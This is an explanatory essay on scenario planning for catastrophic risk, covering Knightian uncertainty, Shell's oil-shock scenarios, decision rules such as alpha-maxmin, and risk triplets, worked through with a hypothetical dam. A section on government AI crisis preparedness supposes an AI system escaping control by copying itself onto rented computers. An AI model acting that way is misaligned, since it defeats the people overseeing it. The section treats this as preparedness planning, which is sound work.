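# Scenario-based planning for catastrophic risk and the illusion of quantifiability

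## Scenarios, probabilities and events nobody listed

Scenario-based planning is a way of preparing for the future by describing a few possible events, working out what each would do, and deciding how to respond. Armed forces, governments, oil companies, banks and insurers use it. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, usually with few or no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Scenarios appeal to people planning for such risks because they can describe a disaster that has never happened without knowing how likely it is. But readers of a long, precise description full of figures may believe that somebody has measured the danger, even when the likelihood of the disaster is unknown.

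### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible course of events and need not say how likely it is, whereas a forecast does. If a meteorologist gives a 70 percent chance of rain, we can test such forecasts by checking how often it rains over many days. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on scenarios. In a workshop report, the IPCC (2023) describes them as plausible accounts of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about such things as prices and the pace of technological change. It adds that they are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario that never comes true has therefore not failed in the way a forecast can. This makes scenarios useful when nobody can forecast, but it also makes their quality hard to judge afterwards.

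A scenario set is all the scenarios that a plan, model or rule considers. Even if each scenario is sound, the set can leave out others that matter, and analysing the listed scenarios more carefully does not fix this.

Suppose a large dam stands above a city, and its planners list three ways it could harm the people below: a gate fails and lets water through, a flood fills the reservoir faster than the dam can release it and water pours over the top, or an earthquake breaches the wall. These three events are the scenario set. For each one, engineers can estimate how fast the water would reach the city, which districts it would cover and how long residents would have to leave, even if they have no idea whether any of it will happen in the next thousand years.

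### What planners can know about an event

Planners may know an event's probability, may have listed the event without an agreed probability, or may not have listed it at all.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight was centrally concerned with how people come to know a probability. They can calculate the probabilities for a perfect die, and throwing it a few hundred thousand times would add nothing. Nobody can calculate from general principles what share of buildings will burn, so insurers count past fires. Champagne makers are in the same position as insurers. Some bottles always burst, but the proportion hardly varies, so producers treat the breakage as one more cost, like labour. Knight proposed to keep the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known.

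Knight called the remaining cases "uncertainty". Nobody can count comparable cases because each situation is "in a high degree unique". His standard example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works. The manufacturer can name the possible outcomes, form an estimate, and even put a figure on how far to trust the estimate, but there are not enough similar decisions to check that figure against. The figure looks exactly like a real probability, since both are fractions between zero and one, and Knight thought this resemblance dangerous. But he did not draw a sharp line between uncertainty and the cases that can be counted. He conceded that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, and that anyone who loosens the standard of similarity far enough can form a class and start counting.

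Many later economists rejected the distinction. *Radical uncertainty*, an essay by the British economist John Kay from the time of the coronavirus pandemic, quotes Milton Friedman as saying that it was not valid, because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. The two sides disagree partly about what a probability is. If it is a personal degree of belief, a planner who would rather bet on a flood than on an earthquake has revealed something about her probabilities, even if she wouldn't state them. She may have none to reveal if a probability is a frequency that a stranger could check. Both sides can accept that a checked frequency and a personal hunch deserve different amounts of trust, even when both are given as "one in a thousand".

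Planners and policy analysts now often use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for cases where the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American research organisation RAND, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. If the dam's gate is of a common type with a long service record at other dams, the risk of its failure comes close to what Knight meant by risk. For the earthquake, one seismologist may hold that the fault under the valley is extinct and another that it is only dormant. They disagree about which model of the fault is right, and averaging their two probabilities would not settle that, though both would put the earthquake on the list.

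An unforeseen development is an event that no scenario in the set describes. For example, a hillside might slide into a reservoir and send a wave over a dam that stays intact. Planners who had not listed this event would have no probability for it.

Planners can miss an event because they never think of it or because they think of it and wrongly rule it out. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, explain the difference with a roulette wheel. American wheels have a pocket marked 00 and European wheels do not. A gambler who has only ever seen European wheels never thinks of 00 when playing at an American one. Another gambler knows both kinds but mistakes the American wheel for a European one and dismisses 00 as impossible. Neither is ready when the ball lands there. At the dam, the landslide may never have occurred to anyone, or a geologist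 may have raised it and been overruled. Brainstorming might help in the first case, but not in the second, because the planners had already considered the landslide and rejected it. The writer Nassim Taleb named extreme and unexpected events after black swans. Faulkner and colleagues point out that black swans belong with the dismissed possibilities, because Europeans had the idea of a black swan for centuries and used it as a byword for something that could not exist.

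There is no standard term for unlisted events. Besides "black swans" there are "unknown unknowns", which Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002 as US Secretary of Defense, and economists use "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness". In *Radical uncertainty*, Kay (2016) recalls a reader who missed the point of black swans by asking which ones were most likely to turn up in the next five years.

"Radical uncertainty" has more than one meaning. Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, apply it to everything that one can neither look up nor represent with a known probability distribution. This includes events nobody could have imagined, but they say their main interest is the wide range of cases between those and merely improbable events, where people can speculate about what might happen and will disagree. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating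 catastrophic harm from advanced AI, use the term more narrowly, to mean that some relevant events cannot even be conceived. They use Knightian uncertainty for events that one can list but not quantify. "Unforeseen development" is therefore the safer label for an event missing from the list.

Carpenter and colleagues also sort events in a different way: those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. In their model, events move only one way. Writing a scenario turns an unimagined event into an imagined one, which may later be observed. The model assumes that nobody ever forgets an imagined event, which is unrealistic for most organisations. The sorting is still useful because it separates having seen an event from knowing its probability. A city that has had one dam failure has observed the event but still has no meaningful estimate of its frequency.

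### Why past cases are scarce

Ordinary harms have usually been counted already. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of drugs that damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, laboratory tests detect it, patient records store the results, and enough cases accumulate for statistical analysis. The shared vocabulary and reporting systems that make this possible took more than a century to build.

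Statisticians have much less data on catastrophes. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, observes that catastrophes tend to be either unprecedented, like a climate tipping point or an AI system out of control, or extremely rare, like a global pandemic from a new virus. In either case, a long period without the event is little evidence of how likely it is. If an event has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring every year, a century will pass without it about 90 percent of the time; if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, about 99 percent of the time. A century without the event therefore does little to distinguish the two probabilities, even though one is ten times the other.

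One can lengthen the record by counting all dams instead of one. But dams differ in age, material, geology and upkeep, and the wider the pool, the less informative it is about this dam. This is an example of Knight's difficulty about classes. Pooling also helps the city less than it helps an insurer. An insurer with thousands of houses can turn a known chance of fire into a steady yearly cost, but the city has only one dam, so its losses will not average out. Knight even claimed that when only a single instance is at issue, the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct. He qualified this almost at once, adding that if someone can calculate the odds, it does not matter how unique the occasion is.

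The process that causes the harm may also change while people are collecting data on it. Farber cites an IPCC projection in which even a moderate emissions path leads, by the end of the 23rd century, to global temperatures last seen about three million years ago. No human record covers such a climate. Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the mistake of assuming that the worst event in memory is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues write that the distribution of losses may itself shift, so that the largest disasters get larger.

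People can anticipate an event without having a frequency for it. Kay points out that many people expected a pandemic before 2020, and he thinks it senseless to ask how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. But that question is very narrow, and how much we can know often depends on how specifically the event is described. The historical record offers some evidence, though not much, about the chance of a serious new pandemic somewhere in the next fifty years.

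### Loss if it happens, and risk

A conditional loss is the harm expected if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is. When engineers at the dam estimate the deaths and damage that would follow an earthquake breach, they are estimating a conditional loss. Suppose a second dam of the same size stood above an identical city, but on stable rock instead of a fault. The two flood maps could be identical, and the conditional loss from a breach would be the same, but the risk would be lower because an earthquake breach would be less likely.

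A standard insurance model, which Carpenter and colleagues borrow as their starting point, keeps the two ingredients apart:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $X(t)$ is the total loss up to time $t$, $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes in that time, and $Z_i$ is the loss in the $i$-th catastrophe. A planner can learn a good deal about $Z$ from a scenario study that gives no information about $N$. In the simple version of the model, where the size of each loss does not depend on how many occur, the average total loss is the average number of events times the average loss per event. Even with carefully drawn flood maps, a tenfold error in the frequency therefore makes the risk estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

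A scenario can be very detailed without including any estimate of its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues open with a request that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, an American federal scheme, sent to insurers. It describes a car bomb exploding in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, at a named street corner with map coordinates to several decimal places. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The program asks insurers to estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and workers' compensation, but not how likely the attack is. That is a sensible request for a scheme that needs to know whether insurers could pay, and the answers will be estimates of losses if the attack happens.

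Someone who sees only the sums of money might mistake them for a measurement of terrorism risk. "Illusion of quantifiability" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, for the false impression that a risk has been measured because a scenario of it is detailed or contains numbers. A conditional loss does not, by definition, measure a risk, but the claim that boards, ministers and voters confuse the two needs evidence. An underwriter who prices terrorism cover presumably remembers that the loss depends on the scenario happening, while a city councillor with one figure in a briefing note may not. Kay believes that people seek "the security of quantification" where none is available, but he offers this as an observation about economics and finance, without experimental evidence. Farber worries more about the opposite failure, in which analysts give too little weight to a possible catastrophe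 because they cannot put a number on it. If the confusion is real, it still has to be weighed against that failure.

Four views of what scenarios can do follow from these difficulties. Some planners, in a tradition that runs from Herman Kahn's work on nuclear war to the oil company Shell, use scenarios to prepare people to act and see no need for probabilities. Others think each scenario should have a probability, so that a risk becomes a set of triplets: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Sceptics reply that such numbers have no basis for unprecedented catastrophes and only look like measurements. Regulators often avoid the argument by using scenarios as fixed tests that a bank or a power station must pass, however likely or unlikely the scenarios are. People who hold these views disagree about three factual questions: whether vivid scenarios distort judgement, whether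 a set of scenarios can ever be complete, and whether the scenarios that authorities prescribed in the past included the dangers that later arose.

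## The case for planning with scenarios and no probabilities

Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had ever fought each other, so he had no past cases from which to estimate how likely such a war was or how it would go, and he wrote scenarios instead. Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points at which somebody must decide. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, still cites this definition. A reader who follows an imagined crisis from a border incident to a missile launch can see where someone might have stopped it. This is worth knowing even if the crisis is very unlikely, and the reader can learn it without assigning the crisis a probability.

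Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. The historian Turnbull (2022) writes in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* that Shell was an early client and that Kahn offered metaphors and historical analogies instead of statistics.

The French economist Pierre Wack directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well for years and then fail just when a company most needs a warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack wanted managers to accept uncertainty as a permanent part of their business and understand the forces behind it, and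 he saw no use in hiring better forecasters.

A probability is also hard to state when a company's own choices affect the outcome. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) argues that, in investment decisions, uncertainty in the business environment interacts with strategy and does not easily reduce to one risk figure.

Farber makes a more cautious case for scenarios in regulation. He would use probabilities wherever analysts have reasonable confidence in them, and scenarios elsewhere. He draws on the legal scholar Robert Verchick, who argues that writing scenarios forces officials to use their imaginations and keeps them from projecting a single future when very different ones are possible.

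### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

From 1965 Shell planned with a forecasting system that set out one year in detail and the next five in outline, on the assumption of steady growth. Longer-term studies inside the company gave reasons to doubt that assumption. Demand for oil was rising so fast that the Middle East would have to make up the shortfall in supply, and Wack and his colleagues doubted that the producing countries would agree to pump so much. They went through the producers one at a time and found none with both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so it would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, and would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground.

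Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares a few days later. Wack wanted planners to separate these elements from what was truly uncertain.

In 1971 the team gave top managers its first four scenarios: growth as usual, a tripling of the tax that host governments took, low economic growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. The managers could not see what to do with them. In September 1972 the team came back with two families of scenarios. In the A family, the supply of oil breaks down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation, and prices rise steeply. In the B family, there is enough oil. The team included the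 B scenarios largely to show managers how much they were taking for granted. One B scenario needed three "miracles": explorers would find huge reserves in every oil region, producing countries would be happy to sell as much as their customers wanted, and, although there would be no spare capacity, no war or accident would ever create a need for it.

Wack thought he had won his audience over, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. So in 1973 he and his team spoke more directly to what managers cared about. They told the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and the refiners that they were about to become a low-growth industry. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. In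 October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, which by Wack's own account convinced any managers whom the presentations had not.

Before the embargo, Shell's leaders extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and began to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Wack adds that Shell, already decentralised, gave its national companies still more freedom because the shock would hit each country differently. According to the magazine's introduction to his article, Shell had another success in 1981, when it sold its surplus oil before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling.

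Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, describes a less happy result in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He traces Shell's costly 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomics, to the 1971 scenario work, in which planners had foreseen a larger share for coal and nuclear power. Shell gave up its stake in 1981, having concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices.

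The scenarios also greatly underestimated the oil price. A Shell paper of January 1971, with the word "probabilistic" in its title, allowed for no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the highest price in any of the scenarios was $6.15. Prices then quadrupled, roughly to the $10 to $12 that Jefferson says he had suggested to Shell's chairman. The scenario writers had the direction and mechanism of the shock right, but even their highest scenario allowed for less than half of the rise. The probabilistic paper was further off, but it was written two years earlier, with less evidence. Defenders of the method think the price matters little. According to an article in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style planning was never really about prediction. Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, is quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history* as holding that forecasting produces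 answers, whereas scenarios had made people ask the right questions.

Shell (2013), in a history of forty years of its scenarios, still traces its reputation for the method to 1973. Some historians doubt the story. Turnbull reports Bretton Fosbrook's view that Wack's scenarios may not have affected Shell's strategy at all, and that they owe their fame to business schools and later self-promotion. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, writes of a "mythologization" of scenarios. She argues that Shell used them to try to persuade governments and the public that the world still needed multinational oil companies, at a time when the producing countries were claiming control of their oil. Turnbull agrees that Shell used scenarios to influence others, but he does not share Fosbrook's doubt. He finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work affected the company, and in British archives that it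 affected Edward Heath's government. However, Wack's papers are hardly independent evidence of his importance, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies were giving governments similar warnings. Shell is also only one company that faced one shock, and there is no similar company that did without scenarios to compare it with.

The Shell case is also an awkward example of planning without probabilities. Wack called the A family of scenarios the most likely outcome. To show that the three miracles would not happen, he used an estimate by Shell's exploration staff of a 30 percent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil region. If there were five such regions and the finds were independent, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be about 1 in 400. By 1973 he regarded the disruption as certain, with only its timing and size in doubt. Shell's planners did not use a probability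 distribution for the oil price, but they still judged which futures to take seriously.

### From driving forces to four stories

Consultants and public bodies have since made scenario planning a routine workshop, in which a small group of experts works with a facilitator and usually produces three to five stories. Suppose the managers of the dam above the city hold such a workshop to decide how much water to keep in the reservoir over the next twenty years.

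The group begins by specifying the decision and the date. Then they list driving forces, meaning anything that could change the decision: the size of floods, the number of people living downstream, the price of electricity, the state of the gates, and the maintenance budget. They separate what is settled from what is open. If the gates will reach the end of their working life in eight years, that happens in every scenario. From the open questions, they pick the two that seem most uncertain and most important, which here are the size of future floods and the growth of the city on the flood plain.

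Each choice becomes an axis with two ends: floods stay as they are or grow, and the city stays as it is or grows. Crossing the axes gives four combinations. The group gives each combination a memorable name and writes a story of how the present could lead to it. In the story where both grow, the council allows building along the river because several years have passed without a serious flood, and then the storms get heavier.

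The group next checks its stories against the usual criteria, which Abdelwahed and colleagues list. Each story should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and a challenge to what the organisation expects, and the stories should differ in structure, not just in degree. "Plausible" means only that the events could happen, and the group does not rank its stories by likelihood. The managers then run their existing plan through all four stories and look for changes that would help in several of them. They can also agree on signposts, which are observations that would show which story the world is starting to resemble.

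Using two axes keeps the work manageable but leaves out most of the driving forces. Ten forces with two possible values each would give 1,024 combinations. None of the four stories at the dam is about a water shortage, because the group chose floods and the city as its axes. Wack had drawn such a grid for Shell's French subsidiary, with the supply of natural gas on one axis and French oil policy on the other. He found that combining obvious uncertainties led to obvious and conflicting advice. Many workshops stop at the grid, but Wack treated it as a first step. He thought planners then had to study the people behind the uncertainties, as his team later did with the oil producers.

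In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson concedes that "hard" scientists find the method hopelessly informal. He suspects it is popular partly because insiders can usually get whatever conclusion they want out of it. But he uses something very like it whenever he thinks hard about the future. He advises starting from a simple baseline, even an improbable one, because that makes it easier to work out what each change would do. Someone studying the next century who thinks a major war is likely might still start from a world without major wars, then add one war at a time.

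There is little good evidence on whether the exercise improves decisions. Its advocates expect it to counter tunnel vision, which is considering only familiar futures, and anchoring, which is relying too heavily on the first assumption raised. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence for these effects mixed. Nathaniel Cooke, who surveyed methods of studying the future for readers concerned with global catastrophes, calls the lack of rigorous evaluation of such tools a major research gap. The positive results he mentions come from a few studies of other techniques, in which experts discuss and vote on emerging issues over several rounds.

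A controlled study of scenario planning would need two groups facing the same decision, one with scenarios and one without, and a way to tell which group decided better. Experimenters cannot wait for the outcome when the disaster may not come for a thousand years. They have to measure something else, such as how many possibilities people consider or how confident they feel, and better scores on those measures would not show that anyone had made a dam safer.

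### Choosing without probabilities

The managers still have to decide how full to keep the reservoir. They cannot compare average outcomes because they have no probabilities with which to weight them. They could instead use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that a full reservoir earns $100 million at best, from electricity and water, and loses $1,000 million at worst, when a flood destroys the dam. A low reservoir earns only $20 million at best, but it has room for most of the flood and loses $50 million at worst. Under maximin, the managers compare only the two losses and keep the reservoir low.

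Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. If the full reservoir could earn $10 billion at best and lose $51 million at worst, the city would still choose the low one under this rule, and would give up the chance of earning billions to avoid $1 million more in possible losses. Farber calls maximin a blunt tool where precaution is expensive.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is a leading critic of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against serious harms before they have proof of them, but he defends a version of it for catastrophes. Farber recounts that Sunstein described several versions of increasing strictness. The mildest requires regulators only to take account of catastrophes, even highly unlikely ones. Under a stronger version, they buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. Under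 the strictest, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it, which Sunstein thought was only sometimes sensible. More recently, he has endorsed maximin itself for catastrophic risks, with safeguards against foolish uses.

Economists have a standard argument that this sort of caution is irrational. In a classic experiment, people can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on one with an unknown mix of the two. Most prefer the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No belief about the second urn justifies this, because if fewer than half of its balls are red, more than half are blue. Farber thinks the preference is more reasonable outside the laboratory, where the possible outcomes may not all be known. If a planner's two models of an ice sheet contradict each other, nobody understands the ice sheet, and it may behave in a way that neither model allows.

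A less extreme rule, alpha-maxmin, takes account of the best outcome as well as the worst. The planner gives each option the score

$$V = \alpha \times \text{worst} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best}$$

and chooses the option with the highest score. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and expresses pessimism. At 1 the rule is the same as maximin, and at 0 only the best outcome counts. For the dam, in millions of dollars:

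$$V_{\text{full}} = -1000\alpha + 100(1-\alpha) = 100 - 1100\alpha$$

$$V_{\text{low}} = -50\alpha + 20(1-\alpha) = 20 - 70\alpha$$

The low reservoir scores higher when $1030\alpha > 80$, that is, when α exceeds about 0.078, so only a strong optimist would fill the reservoir. The managers need not agree on α as long as they all put it above that threshold.

Farber likes the rule because it comes down to three questions that politicians and the public can understand. They ask what the best outcome plausible enough to consider is, what the worst is, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. The officials who ought to make that last judgement then make it openly, instead of leaving it to a modeller. In Farber's more formal version, the best and worst outcomes are the expected results under competing models. If one model gives an expected harm of $1 billion and another $10 billion,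 an official who sets α at 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3 billion. This version still uses probabilities within each model, but not to combine the models' results.

A sceptic could say that α is a probability under another name. If the flood is the worst case for both options, someone who cares only about average money and gives the flood a 7.8 percent chance is also exactly undecided between them. A defender could reply that α expresses an attitude, which an official can state without claiming to know anything about floods. This is a real difference, but an official who has no idea what α should be is not much better off than one who has no idea how likely the flood is.

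Both rules also depend heavily on which scenarios are in the set. Suppose nobody at the workshop thought of drought. If a long drought began when the reservoir was low, the city and its farms would run out of water and lose $2,000 million. With a full reservoir they would get through it, and the result would fall between the best and worst outcomes already on the list.

| Reservoir | Best outcome | Worst outcome listed | Worst outcome with drought |
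|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Low | +20 | −50 | −2,000 |

The low reservoir's score falls to $20 - 2020\alpha$, which is below the full reservoir's $100 - 1100\alpha$ for every α from 0 to 1. The full reservoir is now the better choice for optimists and pessimists, and under maximin. The managers' arithmetic had been correct, but they had left out one event.

This result does not depend on how likely the drought is. Once it is on the list, a drought that comes once in a million years counts as much as one that comes every decade. Farber's questions offer some protection because they limit the list to outcomes that are plausible enough to consider. But deciding what is plausible enough is itself a rough judgement of likelihood. The view that planners can do without probabilities is therefore easier to defend if it refers only to numerical probabilities.

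### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners can also look for a plan that does tolerably well in almost every future, instead of scoring each option on its extremes. RAND researchers developed a method for this called robust decision making. As Farber describes it, analysts run each candidate plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails, revise the plan to handle them, and run it again. They end with a plan that works in more futures than the original, and a description of the futures in which it would still fail.

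For the dam, planners might vary the size of floods, the length of droughts, the growth of the city and the accuracy of weather forecasts. Always keeping the reservoir low fails in long droughts, and always keeping it full fails in the largest floods. So they try a third plan, lowering the water before the flood season and refilling the reservoir afterwards. Suppose this plan fails only when a large flood comes out of season with less than two days' warning. The city can then consider paying for a better warning system without anyone having estimated how likely such a flood is.

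With a robust plan, the city usually pays for protection it may never use. Cooke concedes that in stable fields, such as industrial production, planners do better to work out the best plan for the future they expect. The method is for cases where they have no good reason to expect a particular future.

The results can also give the illusion of quantifiability. If a plan fails in 40 runs out of 1,000, it has failed in 4 percent of the cases that the analysts chose to run, which does not mean that the chance of disaster is 4 percent. The analysts could halve the figure by adding 1,000 easy cases. More runs also cannot reveal a hazard that the model leaves out, such as a landslide when the model includes no hillside.

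### Government capabilities for an AI crisis

Defence planners have long used capability-based planning, in which they ask what they would need to be able to do across many scenarios, not which scenario to expect. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They start from the fact that experts' timelines for advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude, and argue that it is easier to work out what a government would need in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. If an AI model copied itself onto rented computers, someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to have the computers shut down.

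The team considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats that involve AI, and cyber threats that involve AI. For each kind, they chose three either-or distinctions in advance, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit the eight possible combinations. They produced 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another. They also listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use.

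For each scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then grades the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. Officials can apply any of several decision rules. They might count the scenarios in which a capability would help without severe side effects, count only those in which it would change the course of the crisis, or consider only existential scenarios and capabilities that have no substitute.

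So far the team has rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under every rule except the one that counts only decisive capabilities. Institutional mobilisation was decisive in 4 percent of scenarios, whereas containing models already in use was decisive in 32 percent, more than any other capability. The team judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively suggest that a government could begin preparing before its members agree on likelihoods or on how much risk to accept.

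The team calls the numbers illustrative, and there are other reasons for caution. Under every rule, a capability counts only if it is at least partly effective, so one would expect the rankings to be similar. The team also gave every scenario the same weight. To test whether likelihoods matter, they would have to change the weights and see whether the ranking stays the same. They did repeat the calculation separately for each kind of crisis, which is a partial test. But they accept that equal weighting is also a choice, because it gives the most influence to the most common kind of scenario in the set. Their example is a set of 15 American national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Officials used that set to list the capabilities the country needed, and the list leaned towards terrorism as well.

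### Circular A-4

American regulators have had official permission to use scenarios without probabilities since 2003. The permission is in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on cost-benefit analysis. As Farber quotes it, the 2003 text allows an agency that faces very large scientific uncertainty to present "discrete alternative scenarios" without a numerical likelihood for each. The agency should add any information that might help show which scenario is most likely. If the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider doing more research before making the rule.

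Farber complained in 2022 that the passage contains almost nothing on how to construct scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency could describe a mild future and a catastrophic one, as the circular allows, and then decide as if only the mild one existed. He wanted the guidance to mention techniques such as alpha-maxmin and robust decision making, in a format borrowed from environmental impact statements, which many agencies already knew how to write. He also suggested that agencies share standard scenarios where they can, as climate researchers do, so that people can compare results across rules. He did not think any one technique was right for every case, and mainly asked agencies to explain which they had used and why.

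The budget office revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, including the passage that Farber had criticised. That passage allows an agency to describe a catastrophe without giving its probability but provides no method for weighing it against the cost of prevention.

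## The case for giving each scenario a probability

Anyone weighing a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. People who studied the safety of nuclear power stations faced this problem in the 1970s, and two American consultants in the field, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, made probability part of their definition of risk. Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

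### Risk as a set of triplets

In the definition of Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario therefore has a triplet of answers, and the risk is the set of all the triplets:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

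Here $s_i$ describes the $i$-th scenario, $p_i$ is its probability, $x_i$ is the damage it would do, and $N$ is the number of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick add a residual category for everything the analysts have not thought of. They call a list of scenarios and conditional losses without probabilities a hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner.

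By probability, Kaplan and Garrick mean a degree of belief, and they keep the word "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. To give beliefs a common scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. On this view, a planner can give a probability to something that has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick think a lack of data makes probability necessary, though people often cite it as a reason not to use probability.

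Suppose the planners at the dam above the city give their three scenarios these figures:

| Scenario | Annual probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Annual chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate failure | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01101 |
| Water over the top | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.00101 |
| Earthquake breach | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The expected deaths are the probability times the number of deaths. Each scenario adds 0.1 a year, so the total is 0.3. To fill in the last column, the planners start at the bottom and add the probabilities upwards. Only the earthquake can kill 10,000 people. Both the earthquake and the overtopping can kill at least 100, so the chance of that is 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101, and all three scenarios can kill at least 10. (The addition assumes that no two of the events happen in the same year, which makes almost no difference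 with probabilities this small.)

A graph of the last column against the number of deaths is a descending staircase. It stays at 0.01101 up to 10 deaths, drops to 0.00101 up to 100, and then drops to 0.00001 up to 10,000. Each scenario is really a category, since a gate can open by a few centimetres or tear off completely. Kaplan and Garrick would therefore draw a smooth curve through the steps, which they call a risk curve.

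They dislike the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, and prefer probability *and* consequence. All three scenarios at the dam have the same product, but a city can recover from a gate failure and might not recover from the earthquake. In a typical century, the residents would see about one gate failure and nothing worse. Judging by that record, they would put the toll at 0.1 deaths a year, a third of the true average of 0.3.

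An average can also hide disagreement. One of the two seismologists thinks the fault under the valley is extinct, and the other thinks it is only dormant. Suppose an extinct fault would never breach the dam, a dormant one would do so once in 50,000 years, and the planners find the two models equally credible. The average is 1 in 100,000 a year, the figure in the table, although neither seismologist believes it. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition replaces each single probability with a distribution over possible frequencies, and the risk curve with a family of curves. The planners would draw two curves and give each a 50 percent chance of being right. One stops at 100 deaths, while the other continues to 10,000 at a frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year. The expected toll from earthquakes is then either zero or 0.2 deaths a year, and the city can see what it would gain from a better study of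 the fault.

### Event trees and fault trees

The planners still need a source for their probabilities. They can count gate failures at other dams, but perhaps no dam like this one has ever overtopped. Engineers handle this by breaking the rare event into more common ones.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. At the dam, it might start with a flood so large that the operators must open the gates, which happens about once in 20 years. The water passes safely if the gates open and pours over the top if they stay shut. The annual chance of overtopping is therefore the chance of the flood, 0.05, times the chance that the gates stay shut during it.

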